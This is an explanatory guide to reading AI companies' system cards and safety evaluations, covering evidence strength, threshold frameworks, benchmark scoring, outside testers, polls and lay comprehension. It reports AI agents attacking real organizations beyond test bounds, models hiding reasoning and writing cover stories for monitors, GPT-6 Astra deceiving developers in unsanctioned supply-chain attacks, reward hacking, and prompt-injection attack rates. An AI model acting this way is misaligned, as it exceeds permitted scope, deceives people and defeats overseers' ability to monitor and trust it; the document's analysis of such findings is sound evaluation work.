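Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader initially sees a 50% chance that a danger is real. The company would issue a warning 90% of the time if the danger were real and 60% of the time if it weren't, because warnings attract attention. The warning then raises the reader's estimate to 60%. If the company were equally likely to issue the warning in both cases, the estimate would stay at 50%. It would fall below 50% only if the company were more likely to warn when the danger wasn't real than when it was, which is hard to believe even of a cynical company.

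Now suppose an outside laboratory confirms the danger with a test that detects 80% of real dangers and wrongly confirms 10% of imaginary ones. The odds that the danger is real rise eightfold to 12 to 1, a probability of about 92%. The sensible response to a conflict of interest is therefore to look for an outside test like this one.

A company that wants to sell a model also has a reason to play down its risks, so anyone who discounts its claim that a model is dangerous should discount a claim that the model is safe at least as much. A warning deserves somewhat more belief when it costs the company money. Anthropic gave up general sales of Mythos Preview for a time, although it gained a great deal of publicity. Mowshowitz believed the company in April partly because major technology firms had joined the project and a bluff would soon have backfired.

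From weakest to strongest, the usual kinds of support are:

| Support | What it adds | Example from the Mythos dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Company assertion | A claim that others can hold the company to | "Thousands" of serious flaws |
| Published method | Outsiders can look for shortcuts | Critics saw that a browser's sandbox was off |
| Outside test | Someone else chooses the task and reports the result | The UK institute's simulated network |
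| Replication | Other teams reach the same result separately | None in full for the OpenBSD find under Anthropic's conditions |
| Real event | The capability has effects outside a test | Firefox's 271 repairs |

The order is only a guide, because evidence for a related claim can look like stronger support than it is. Fort's experiment resembles a replication, but the task was easier. The institute ran a proper outside test, but it tested attacks on networks. A reader should first check whether the evidence concerns the same claim, then judge how strong it is.

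Schneier's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security) proposes independent audits, mandatory disclosure of overall performance figures and funded access for academic researchers, which would move more claims down this table. EFF asked OpenAI for similar access in 2019.

### The intrusions of 2026

Companies disclosed several real incidents that summer. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed an attack on its systems. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out during a cybersecurity test, according to its technical report on the incident. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had taken part. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. In September, Anthropic disclosed another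 case, according to Reuters, and OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites, according to the Associated Press.

In all the hacking tests, developers wanted the models to attack something. The models went outside the intended bounds by attacking real organizations. This confirmed that AI agents could break into working systems that no tester had built, which the UK institute's simulation couldn't show. It also confirmed that companies could lose control of their own tests.

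The intrusions did not settle the argument about Mythos Preview. The Hugging Face attack came three months after Anthropic's April warning and involved another company's models. The warning was also about criminals deliberately misusing a model, whereas the intrusions were accidents that occurred while the models' developers were using them.

Some critics extended the marketing charge to the attack itself. Thickstun, in *Be skeptical of OpenAI's rogue hacker agent story*, recalled GPT-2 and argued that when OpenAI proclaims how dangerous AI is, investors hear how powerful it is. That may be true, but the victim disclosed the attack before OpenAI had identified its own agents as the culprits, and a publicity campaign would be unlikely to start that way. Thickstun's point applies better to how OpenAI told the story afterwards than to whether the attack took place.

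### A warning without a card

On 24 November 2026, Axios published a warning that readers could hardly check. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources and reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' most powerful internal models could be safely released. The sources said the models had become difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. Some models hid their reasoning or wrote a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Insiders disagreed about whether the problem could be fixed, and some wanted to stop training new models.

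These models were unreleased, so they had no system card. Mills names no model as uncontrollable and gives no test, failure rate or threshold. "Many employees" appears without a total to compare it to, and the two dozen sources include people outside the companies. To check the claim, a reader would need to know how often a model broke out of its restrictions, under what instructions, and how often monitors caught it.

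The story has some value even without those figures. Marketing doesn't explain well why employees would anonymously accuse their executives of putting profit first, though employees can have their own reasons to talk. Two dozen sources are also better evidence than one, provided they aren't all repeating the same internal rumour, the way so many critics cited Fort's experiment. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra give some support to the claim about hidden reasoning, though OpenAI had mostly told that model to evade monitoring.

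Neither company denied the story in its reply. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so had downsides, and that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. These statements are compatible with the sources' account, but they don't confirm that anyone had lost control of a model.

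Within hours, other outlets had made the claim stronger. Axios had already put "too powerful to ever release" in its headline, although its sources were still arguing about whether a solution existed. Raw Story's *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified new models 'too dangerous to release'* (2026) described worried employees as terrified. Its summary mentioned the insiders who wanted training to stop but left out those who thought the problem could be fixed. It also quoted a senator who called the alarm "nearly universal", a much stronger claim than "many employees".

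TMZ's *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Worried Models Becoming Too Powerful to Ever Release* (2026) left out the companies' replies. Axios had described models showing less of their work, but TMZ told readers it was now "impossible to know what the A.I. is thinking". It reported that employees thought their leaders were out of touch with the risks, then ended by saying that "industry leaders are seriously concerned".

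IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* was more careful. It attributed the claims to Axios throughout and included both replies. But it said "the supplied material" gave no date or further details for the Hugging Face attack, even though OpenAI and METR had published reports on it three months earlier.

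## How to compare findings from different companies

Comparing companies' verdicts or scores, the usual way people try to learn which company's AI is most dangerous, rarely works because each company defines its own thresholds and designs most of its own tests. A comparison is more reliable when one outside body gives several models the same test, but even then a different test can reverse the ranking.

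### The threshold scales side by side

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework that names the capability levels at which they promise stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind calls its levels critical capability levels. The table paraphrases OpenAI's framework of April 2025, Google DeepMind's of September 2025, and the thresholds Anthropic applied in its 2026 system cards. Companies revise these frameworks, so anyone who quotes a level should say which version it comes from.

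| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry, lower level | CB-1: significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use known weapons | High: gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, in creating known threats | CBRN uplift 1: helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Biology and chemistry, higher level | CB-2: significantly helps more capable attackers make novel weapons | Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or builds a threat from start to finish without people | None |
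| Cybersecurity | Second tier: runs cyber operations completely and autonomously | High: removes obstacles to attacking on a large scale. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened systems unaided, or carries out a new kind of attack given only a broad goal | Cyber uplift 1: helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| AI research | Fully automates AI research at the company, or doubles the pace of its overall progress | High: equals giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Acceleration 1: has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. Automation 1: can do the work of any AI research team at Google for a similar cost |

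(CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

CB-1 and OpenAI's High level in biology are the closest match, since both concern people with little training and weapons that already exist. But OpenAI measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021. Search engines and free chatbots have improved a great deal since then, so a new model could count as High even if it adds almost nothing to what a novice can get elsewhere today.

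Google DeepMind's level in the same row depends on expected harm, which is roughly:

added harm = number of attempts × increase in the success rate × harm per success

In principle, a model could therefore cross the line because more people were attempting attacks, without becoming more capable. Google DeepMind also classifies attackers by their resources, while the other two companies classify them mainly by training, so a virologist with no money would rank low on resources but would not be a novice. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds for its tests that are meant to trigger before a model reaches a critical level, so "Gemini triggered an alert" is a weaker claim than "GPT-6.2 Astra meets High".

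Companies' thresholds probably differ most in AI research. In November, OpenAI concluded that GPT-6.2 Astra met its High level, while Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its own threshold. OpenAI's High level requires the equivalent of a good assistant for each researcher, whereas Anthropic's threshold requires the whole company to progress twice as fast, so these findings don't show that OpenAI had the better research model. A model that made progress 1.9 times as fast would miss Anthropic's threshold but might well meet OpenAI's High level, and it would fall far short of the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's definition of Critical.

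The levels also have different consequences. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model, but for a Critical model it needs them during development too.

Comparing what the levels describe is safer than comparing their names. For example, one could write, "OpenAI concluded that GPT-6.2 Astra could help novices create known biological or chemical weapons, and Anthropic took precautions in case Mythos 5 could." This wording also distinguishes a capability a company says it has found from one it is only guarding against.

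### Why two scores may not be comparable

Percentages are harder to compare than they look, because the testers' choices can change a score more than switching to another model would. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example from the Virology Capabilities Test, a SecureBio benchmark that asks models what has gone wrong in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI used a version with one correct answer per question and reported 59% for both o3 and its predecessor, o1. SecureBio later tested both models with its recommended version, which requires the model to pick out every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. Someone who read only OpenAI's card would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology, when the easier version may have been unable to show the improvement.

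The scoring rule can matter even more. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, OpenAI's 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra includes partial credit for unfinished tasks. Another published figure for the same test, 20.6%, counts only complete successes. If a table showed both without explanation, readers would see a 52-point gap that the difference in scoring alone could produce.

Which model scores higher can also depend on the scoring rule. Suppose a test has ten tasks of ten steps each. Model A completes seven steps of every task, while model B finishes two tasks and completes no steps of the other eight. With partial credit, A scores 70% and B scores 20%. If only finished tasks count, A scores 0% and B still scores 20%. For a hacking test, the stricter rule is usually the better measure of immediate danger, because an attacker may gain nothing from 70% of a break-in, but partial credit gives earlier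 warning that a model is improving.

Testers also differ in how many attempts they allow. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds 10% of the time would score about 65% if the testers allowed ten attempts and counted any success. Both figures are correct, but 10% is closer to what a user sees on asking once, while 65% is closer to what an attacker who keeps trying can achieve.

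Two models that tie on one set of tasks can be far apart on another. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview the same expert-level hacking tasks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports scores of 71.4% and 68.6%, a gap within the margin of error. But Mythos Preview was far ahead on the browser flaws in ExploitBench.

Even within one test, the mix of easy and hard tasks affects the result. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success on easy challenges rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra, but only from 15% to 30% at the next difficulty level. A company could accurately say that its new model was "more than four times as good" or "twice as good", depending on which challenges it counted.

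Testers may also unintentionally set up some models better than others. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in early summer 2025 and published their findings that August. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*, Anthropic admitted that its set-up might have disadvantaged OpenAI's models, especially on tasks involving external tools. Anthropic wrote that designing test scenarios involves "an enormous number of degrees of freedom". It looked for misbehaviour in difficult staged situations, so its results are also weak evidence of how often either company's models misbehave in ordinary use.

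Safeguards can swamp every other difference, as GPT-6 Astra's 2.4% under standard access and 92% under OpenAI's tier for approved defenders showed.

A score with no human comparison is hard to interpret. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six biology and chemistry tests only with those of earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications, Gemini beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. This comparison is slightly unfair to the experts, because they had taken the harder version of the virology test.

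Finally, companies' findings can differ because they grade answers differently. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) measured cheating on programming tasks with hidden tests, with an AI judge, and by checking whether the model had edited the test files. The AI judge was highly effective in clear cases, and the hidden tests added little. If one company uses an AI judge and another only checks for edited files, the second may report less cheating simply because it misses other kinds.

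### STREAM and what companies leave out

Readers can allow for these differences only if the card describes them. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies to design STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

- **Threat relevance:** what danger the test bears on, what result would rule the capability in or out, and an example question.
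- **Construction and grading:** how many questions there are, how the developer scores them, and whether graders agree.
- **Elicitation:** which version of the model took the test, with which safeguards, and how the testers drew out its abilities.
- **Performance:** average or best scores, the number of runs, and the uncertainty.
- **Baseline:** how human experts did, or another comparison if a human one isn't feasible.
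- **Interpretation:** what the developer concluded, what evidence would have changed its mind, and who disagreed.

STREAM assesses how well a developer reports a test, so a company could earn full marks for clearly describing a useless test. The first version also covers only benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method, and not uplift trials or attempts by experts to break the model. A company can withhold a detail that would help attackers and still get credit if an independent body has seen the detail and confirms this in the card.

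In October 2025, Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two analysts usually judged each test separately and marked each criterion satisfied, partly satisfied or not satisfied. All three researchers then settled disagreements, by majority vote if necessary, and sent their judgments to the companies for comment.

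The study found that each company could learn from the others. For 16 of the 23 criteria in its tally, at least one report satisfied the criterion fully or in part, but no report came close to that total on a single test. The o3 report satisfied 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Opus 4's best was 11 of 23, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 5 of 19. All three reports used some version of the Virology Capabilities Test, but Google DeepMind reported the uncertainty and left out the human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse.

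No report met the remaining seven criteria. None gave an example question, full details of elicitation, or concrete conditions under which the company would have reached a different conclusion. Anthropic described a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons without showing one, so readers couldn't tell whether the questions tested easily found facts or difficult planning. In November 2026, the Mythos 5.2 card still gave no concrete conditions that would have led to a different conclusion about CB-2.

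These counts are a poor basis for ranking the companies. Reed and colleagues looked at only one report from each, all published before STREAM existed. They said reasonable people could disagree with some of their judgments, and all three reviewers had helped write the standard. More importantly, they chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available. Some other companies had published no report for their best models, or too little about biology and chemistry to assess.

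### What Evaluation Cards add

STREAM helps an expert check one report at a time. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *EVALUATION CARDS*, built a tool that gathers published results from many sources and shows readers what is missing. (Despite the name, it is separate from the EvalCards proposal by Dhar and colleagues.) It covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results, and flags four things:

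- whether there is enough information to run the test again;
- how complete the documentation is;
- whether the developer or an outsider reported the score;
- whether scores from different sources are comparable.

The tool also traces each score to the part of the test that produced it. For example, the 0.994 in "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" is the model's accuracy on the advanced questions in a 500-question version of the test. Researchers can see which technical settings are missing, while other readers get a plain sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." The tool doesn't grade or rank developers.

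Its results show that readers can rarely check one source against another. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. When several organizations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Some of these gaps are probably noise, because the tool applies the same threshold to every test and ignores chance variation. Even so, a reader who finds a 5-point gap between two companies' models should first suspect a difference in how the tests were set up.

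Developers also documented their tests worse than outsiders did. For 180 pairings with scores from both, outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, and developers supplied none. These figures cover only what the tool could collect, so a setting in an appendix it missed would count as not supplied. The tool is also little help with private tests like Anthropic's 33 weapons questions, because outsiders have no results to compare.

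### When one outsider tests several models

An outside tester can give every model the same tasks, tools and grader. This removes most of the problems above, though the result still depends on which tasks the tester chose.

In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other programs depend on. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. During the runs, Astra invented people to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity.

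OpenAI's own tests of whether models overstep their instructions had put Astra and Sol in the opposite order:

| Test | Tester | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks a planted target outside the assignment | OpenAI | 0% | 55.4% |
| Receives a higher-severity flag in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | OpenAI | 34 | 73 |
| Completes an unsanctioned supply-chain attack | AISI | 29.2% | 6.3% |

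The testers switched off safeguards in both the first and last rows, so safeguards don't explain the reversal between them. The situations were different, and OpenAI may have corrected one form of overreach without correcting another. The middle row leaves out a similar split. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that Astra received fewer flags overall but more for searching for credentials, such as passwords. Which model is better behaved therefore depends on the situation.

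The 29.2% also doesn't account for the fact that Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told Astra to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A real supervisor could have refused. However, Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets after AISI rewrote the instructions to make clear that only the local environment was in scope. AISI considered the main limitation to be that Astra might have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation.

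AISI is part of the UK government and has no model to sell, but all three models in this test came from OpenAI. The figures don't show whether Claude or Gemini would have done the same, and a headline about Astra could easily make OpenAI look uniquely reckless.

AISI sometimes compares companies' models directly. On one set of cybersecurity tasks, it found that V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which had come out five months earlier. This comparison is a much better basis for judging the gap between the two companies than their own cards could provide, but it applies only to those tasks.

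Readers can also mistake results from two AISI tests for results from one. On 1 December, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* said the results showed the Astra models to be "far more capable than Claude Mythos Preview" at finding attack paths. But the Mythos result dates from April and comes from an easier network, where AISI had planted a way in. The claim may be true, but confirming it would require running Mythos on Zero Energy.

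Both Astra models scored 100%, so the success rate doesn't distinguish them, but time and cost do. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the newer model typically took 15.4 hours and $168 per run, while the older one took 42.6 hours and $429. A set-up error had also given the models more access than AISI intended, and no security team was watching the network. These flaws weaken the claim that either model could break into a well-defended company more than they weaken the comparison between the two.

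### Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker

On the same day, Gray Swan (2026), a security company founded by Carnegie Mellon researchers, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public ranking that covers many companies and uses 17 benchmarks. The most widely reported benchmark measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to get a high score without doing the task. GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8% of the time across 25 scenarios, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 were at 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 at 50.9% and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8%.

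The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is too large to dismiss as noise, but small gaps between the lowest rates mean little. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, so the whole difference between the OpenAI and Anthropic models could come from a single scenario. It is also unclear which rate was the lowest. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which like iAfrica relied on a TechCrunch report, calls 0.8% the lowest rate. In its own announcement, Gray Swan says the lowest rates run from 0.7% to 9.5% and doesn't include GPT-6.2 Astra among the models that achieved them.

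The order changes on indirect prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material the model reads. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, with attackers succeeding within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3%. By the formula for repeated attempts, if each attempt had the same independent chance of success, 94.3% would correspond to about 17% per attempt, and 2.3% to about one in 650. A company that reported only single attempts could publish the 17% figure and look far safer than it does in the tracker.

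One Google model therefore has the worst reported result on one benchmark, and a different Google model has the best on the other. These figures don't show which company is safest. They also don't rank models by dangerous capability. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra, the model with the reported 0.8%, as Critical in cybersecurity. But reward hacking can distort capability scores. NIST, the US standards agency, warns evaluators to think about loopholes in their tasks, because a model that finds one can pass a test without having the skill.

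The cheating rates describe 25 test scenarios, and at least one news report generalized them too far. Heute's *Diese KI-Modelle tricksen am häufigsten*, an Austrian report, said that the two worst models use unfair tricks on more than half of all tasks. A user whose tasks offer no loophole would see no reward hacking from either model. Fakti.bg was more careful and noted that a model's results can differ greatly between types of test.

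Gray Swan says it funds its public tests itself, controls what it publishes and has a policy on conflicts of interest. It also conducts private evaluations for AI labs and sells security services, so it has an interest in keeping the business of the companies it ranks. Nvidia helped develop 12 of the 17 benchmarks. There is no obvious sign that this led to favourable treatment, since Nvidia's models were among the worst on both reward hacking and prompt injection. Gray Swan lets others examine and reuse its results, which is a better check than its assurances alone.

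### How disclosing more can make a company look worse

A company that publishes more tests gives reporters more chances to find something alarming. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two companies have equally safe models and that each test has a 10% chance of producing an alarming result. The chance of at least one such result is 41% for a company that publishes five tests and over 98% for a company that publishes 40. The second company will probably get the worse headlines, even though readers know much more about its model.

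The headlines about Claude and blackmail are partly an example, because Anthropic had chosen to run that test and publish the result.

Corrections create a similar problem, because a company that changed its card quietly would seem to have made fewer mistakes than one that listed its changes. OpenAI keeps a dated list of changes to the GPT-6 Astra card, which include the removal of a comparison chart to reduce confusion.

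Documentation scores don't fully solve this. Mamirov and colleagues thought OpenAI's GPT-5 documentation had the most extensive safety evaluation sections of the five they reviewed, yet they name xAI but not OpenAI among the companies that reached about 80% for completeness. Their company scores average several models, so thin documentation for one model can lower the score of a company that documents another very well.

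A missing card is the extreme case, because it gives reporters nothing to quote. Three cases from 2025 turned out differently:

- Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March, as an experimental model, and published its first card about three weeks later. A fuller report followed in June, and by October Reed and colleagues counted it among the most detailed available.
- xAI released Grok 4 in July without a card and published one in August. By the end of the year, Mamirov and colleagues could review documentation for its successor, Grok 4.1, that covered resistance to attack and dangerous uses.
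- OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April and told TechCrunch that it would not get a separate system card because it wasn't a frontier model, meaning one of the most advanced.

When a company releases a model without a system card, the public can remain unaware of dangerous behavior, as happened with GPT-4.1. According to The Decoder, Anthropic tested the model that summer and found that it cooperated with little resistance when asked to plan terrorist attacks and design biological weapons. The tests were artificial and run by a competitor, but they gave the public information that OpenAI had not provided in a card at launch.

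By late 2026, OpenAI was publishing the cards for its main models on or around launch day. The more serious gap in disclosure concerned models that companies use internally but have not released. A reader who compares companies should mark any test that a company hasn't published as "unknown", because leaving it out treats a missing result as a good one.

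## Which decisions citizens can make with these findings

A finding is decision-relevant if it could change what a particular reader chooses, which depends on the reader's options as well as on the finding. A reader can fully understand a finding and still have no use for it. For example, someone who learns that Claude Mythos 5.2 stayed below CB-2 will probably not act any differently.

### The value of information

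Decision theorists have a measure for this. The value of information is the expected gain from choosing after a finding rather than before it, a definition that *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* traces to a 1961 book by Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer. In symbols:

value of information = Σ P(f) × max E[U(a) | f] − max E[U(a)]

Here f is a possible finding, P(f) is its probability, a is a choice and U is how good the outcome is. The first term is the average result of making the best choice after each possible finding. The second is the result of making the best choice now.

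Suppose a woman is thinking of letting an AI agent handle her email. In this invented example, the help is worth $200 a year to her. She thinks there is a 10% chance that strangers can easily hijack the agent. If they can, using it would cost her an average of $1,000 a year.

1. If she has to choose now, access is worth 200 − 0.1 × 1,000 = $100, so she grants it.
2. If a perfect test could tell her which kind of agent it is, she would grant access 90% of the time, gaining $200, and refuse it 10% of the time, gaining nothing. That averages $180.
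3. The test is therefore worth $80 to her.

The test's value drops to $46 if it catches only 80% of the bad agents and wrongly flags 10% of the good ones.

Her neighbour's mailbox holds only newsletters, and a hijacking would cost him $50. He would gain overall from using either kind of agent, so he'll grant access whatever the test finds, and the result is worth nothing to him. Stanford University's teaching notes *Value-of-Information* give the general rule that information is worth nothing to someone whose decision it will not change. They add that free information can't make anyone worse off. That holds for a reader who interprets the information correctly, which we can't safely assume of people reading system cards.

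### What citizens can decide

| Decision | A finding that could change it | Whether cards report it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to use a product | How often it is wrong on the kind of task the person has in mind | Often, on tests the developer chose |
| What access to give an agent | How easily outsiders can hijack it, and how often it oversteps | In part, and rarely in a form that allows comparison between companies |
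| What precautions to take | Whether attacks are becoming faster or cheaper | They report the capability but can't show who is using it |
| Which policy or candidate to support | Whether safeguards and companies' own judgments hold up | They give the verdict, but often not what would have changed it |
| Whether to press a representative or regulator | A missing card, an unpublished test or an unstated threshold | Only by omission |

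Dangerous capability findings have little bearing on whether to use a product. If someone cancels a subscription because OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, attackers can still do what they could before, though the person may want to cancel as a protest. Someone who asks a chatbot about their medication would learn more from the system card's sections on health and factual errors.

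Ordinary users can gain most from these findings when deciding how much access to give an agent. Gray Swan found huge differences in how well models resist hidden instructions over 15 attempts, and a stranger could easily make that many by email. A user could pick a more resistant model, let the agent read messages but not send them, or keep it away from accounts that hold money. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, GPT-6 Astra sometimes treated an automated reply as permission to attack, which suggests that users who want to approve an agent's riskier actions should do so personally.

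GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on turning known software flaws into working attacks is a reason to install updates quickly. Once a software maker releases a fix, attackers can study it to find the original flaw, and a capable model could speed up that work. People who put off updates for weeks might therefore turn on automatic updates, but those who already use them have nothing to change. Households can do almost nothing with biological findings, since hardly any would prepare differently for a model at CB-1 than for one at CB-2.

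The findings matter more at an election. One vote rarely decides an election, but everyone benefits from a better policy. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a voter has a one in ten million chance of deciding an election, and that the better policy is worth $100 to each of 100 million people. Her vote for it is worth $1,000 to the public on average. If she would otherwise have abstained, a finding with a one in twenty chance of leading her to vote for the better policy would be worth $50, provided that it doesn't mislead her.

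Voters who want outside testing of AI models whatever the findings may still be unsure whether the rules should apply before a company releases a model or before it starts using the model internally. Evidence about internal models could settle that question for them. The difference between OpenAI's test results and the institute's on how often Astra oversteps also shows what a country would miss if it relied on developers' tests alone.

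Even a gap in a system card can be useful to a citizen writing to a representative or regulator. The citizen could ask, for example, what feasibility score would have led Anthropic to decide that Mythos 5.2 had crossed CB-2. The company could answer that question and an official could pursue it, so it is easier to act on than "Is AI going to kill us?"

### What the polls of autumn 2026 measured

Four national polls show that Americans were worried about AI, and most wanted more oversight or slower development. The table draws on CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), the Reuters report in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and the Associated Press story in Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Quinnipiac's sample details come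 from Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*.

| Poll | Dates and sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September; 2,051 adults; ±2.5 points | Whether AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most worry that they will |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Four days to 20 September; 1,277 adults; ±3 points | Whether AI companies have gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society | 73% worry that they haven't |
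| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September; 1,202 adults; ±3.5 points | Concern that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |
| AP-NORC | Published 8 October; the story gives no sample size | The speed of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86% supported independent safety standards even if those standards slowed development. About 4 in 10 people in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party on AI.

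These answers are sensitive to wording. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% were concerned that AI "could potentially" threaten human survival, and someone who puts the chance at 1% can honestly say yes to that. When an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll asked about a "high risk" of human extinction, only 33% saw one, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. In the same poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems. Reuters/Ipsos also found that 73% put safe development ahead of staying ahead of other countries. Because 73% is the result for several different questions in these polls, a post with the line "73% of Americans fear AI" leaves unclear which question people answered.

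Small changes in poll results also warrant caution. Reuters/Ipsos found that 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August. If both polls had a margin of error of 3 points, the margin for the change is about 4 points, so the rise could easily be noise.

Some poll questions also combine dangers that call for different responses. Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), a poll for an advocacy group, asked whether AI could soon be used in dangerous ways, "for instance by developing biological, chemical, radioactive and/or nuclear weapons or blackmailing users". Of the 2,000 adults, 63% said yes. Nobody can tell how many were thinking of weapons and how many of blackmail, which had been in the news that May because of Anthropic's staged test.

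Quinnipiac asked a better question, which made people choose between two worries. More chose humans using AI to do harm (52%) than autonomous agents doing it (33%). The first group should probably pay most attention to uplift trials and safeguards, and the second to tests of propensity. But the poll doesn't show whether anyone in either group had seen such findings or would have understood them. All of these polls measure only concern and trust, so someone who is very concerned after reading a card carefully gives the same answer as someone who is very concerned after seeing a headline about HAL 9000.

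Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a July 2026 survey that tested 5,154 adults' knowledge of AI by asking whether 12 statements about it were accurate. The average score was 48%, about what guessing would produce if everyone had to choose between two answers. People who used AI every day scored 49%, although 82% of them said they understood the basics. The participants came from a non-random online panel, so the exact figures may not hold for the whole country. Using AI seems to make people more confident without teaching them much about it, which leaves them poorly prepared to read a system card.

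### Whether lay readers understand a card

No published study seems to have tested whether ordinary people understand the system card of a leading AI model. In the closest study, *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025), 235 participants read either a full report on an AI system or a short card with the same content. They included 105 members of the public, chosen to resemble the US population in age, sex and race. Each participant wrote an email to the system's operator, either asking them to remove the system or thanking them for it, and gave reasons. Two of the researchers graded the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used.

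Members of the public scored 1.91 with the report and 2.92 with the card, which also let them finish about a minute sooner. The improvement is large, but even with the card they stayed below the middle of the scale, while compliance experts reached 3.59. The study also provides little evidence about dangerous capabilities. It used two imaginary systems, a supermarket checkout that recognizes faces and a car park camera that reads number plates, and most people can picture what might go wrong with either. An email can be persuasive even if the writer has misunderstood a figure.

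Bogucka and colleagues also describe an experiment by Bracamonte and others, in which non-experts found longer model cards harder to understand than a short one, but the short card made them trust the AI slightly less. Companies that want people to trust their AI therefore have a small incentive to write longer cards.

### When published information changes behaviour

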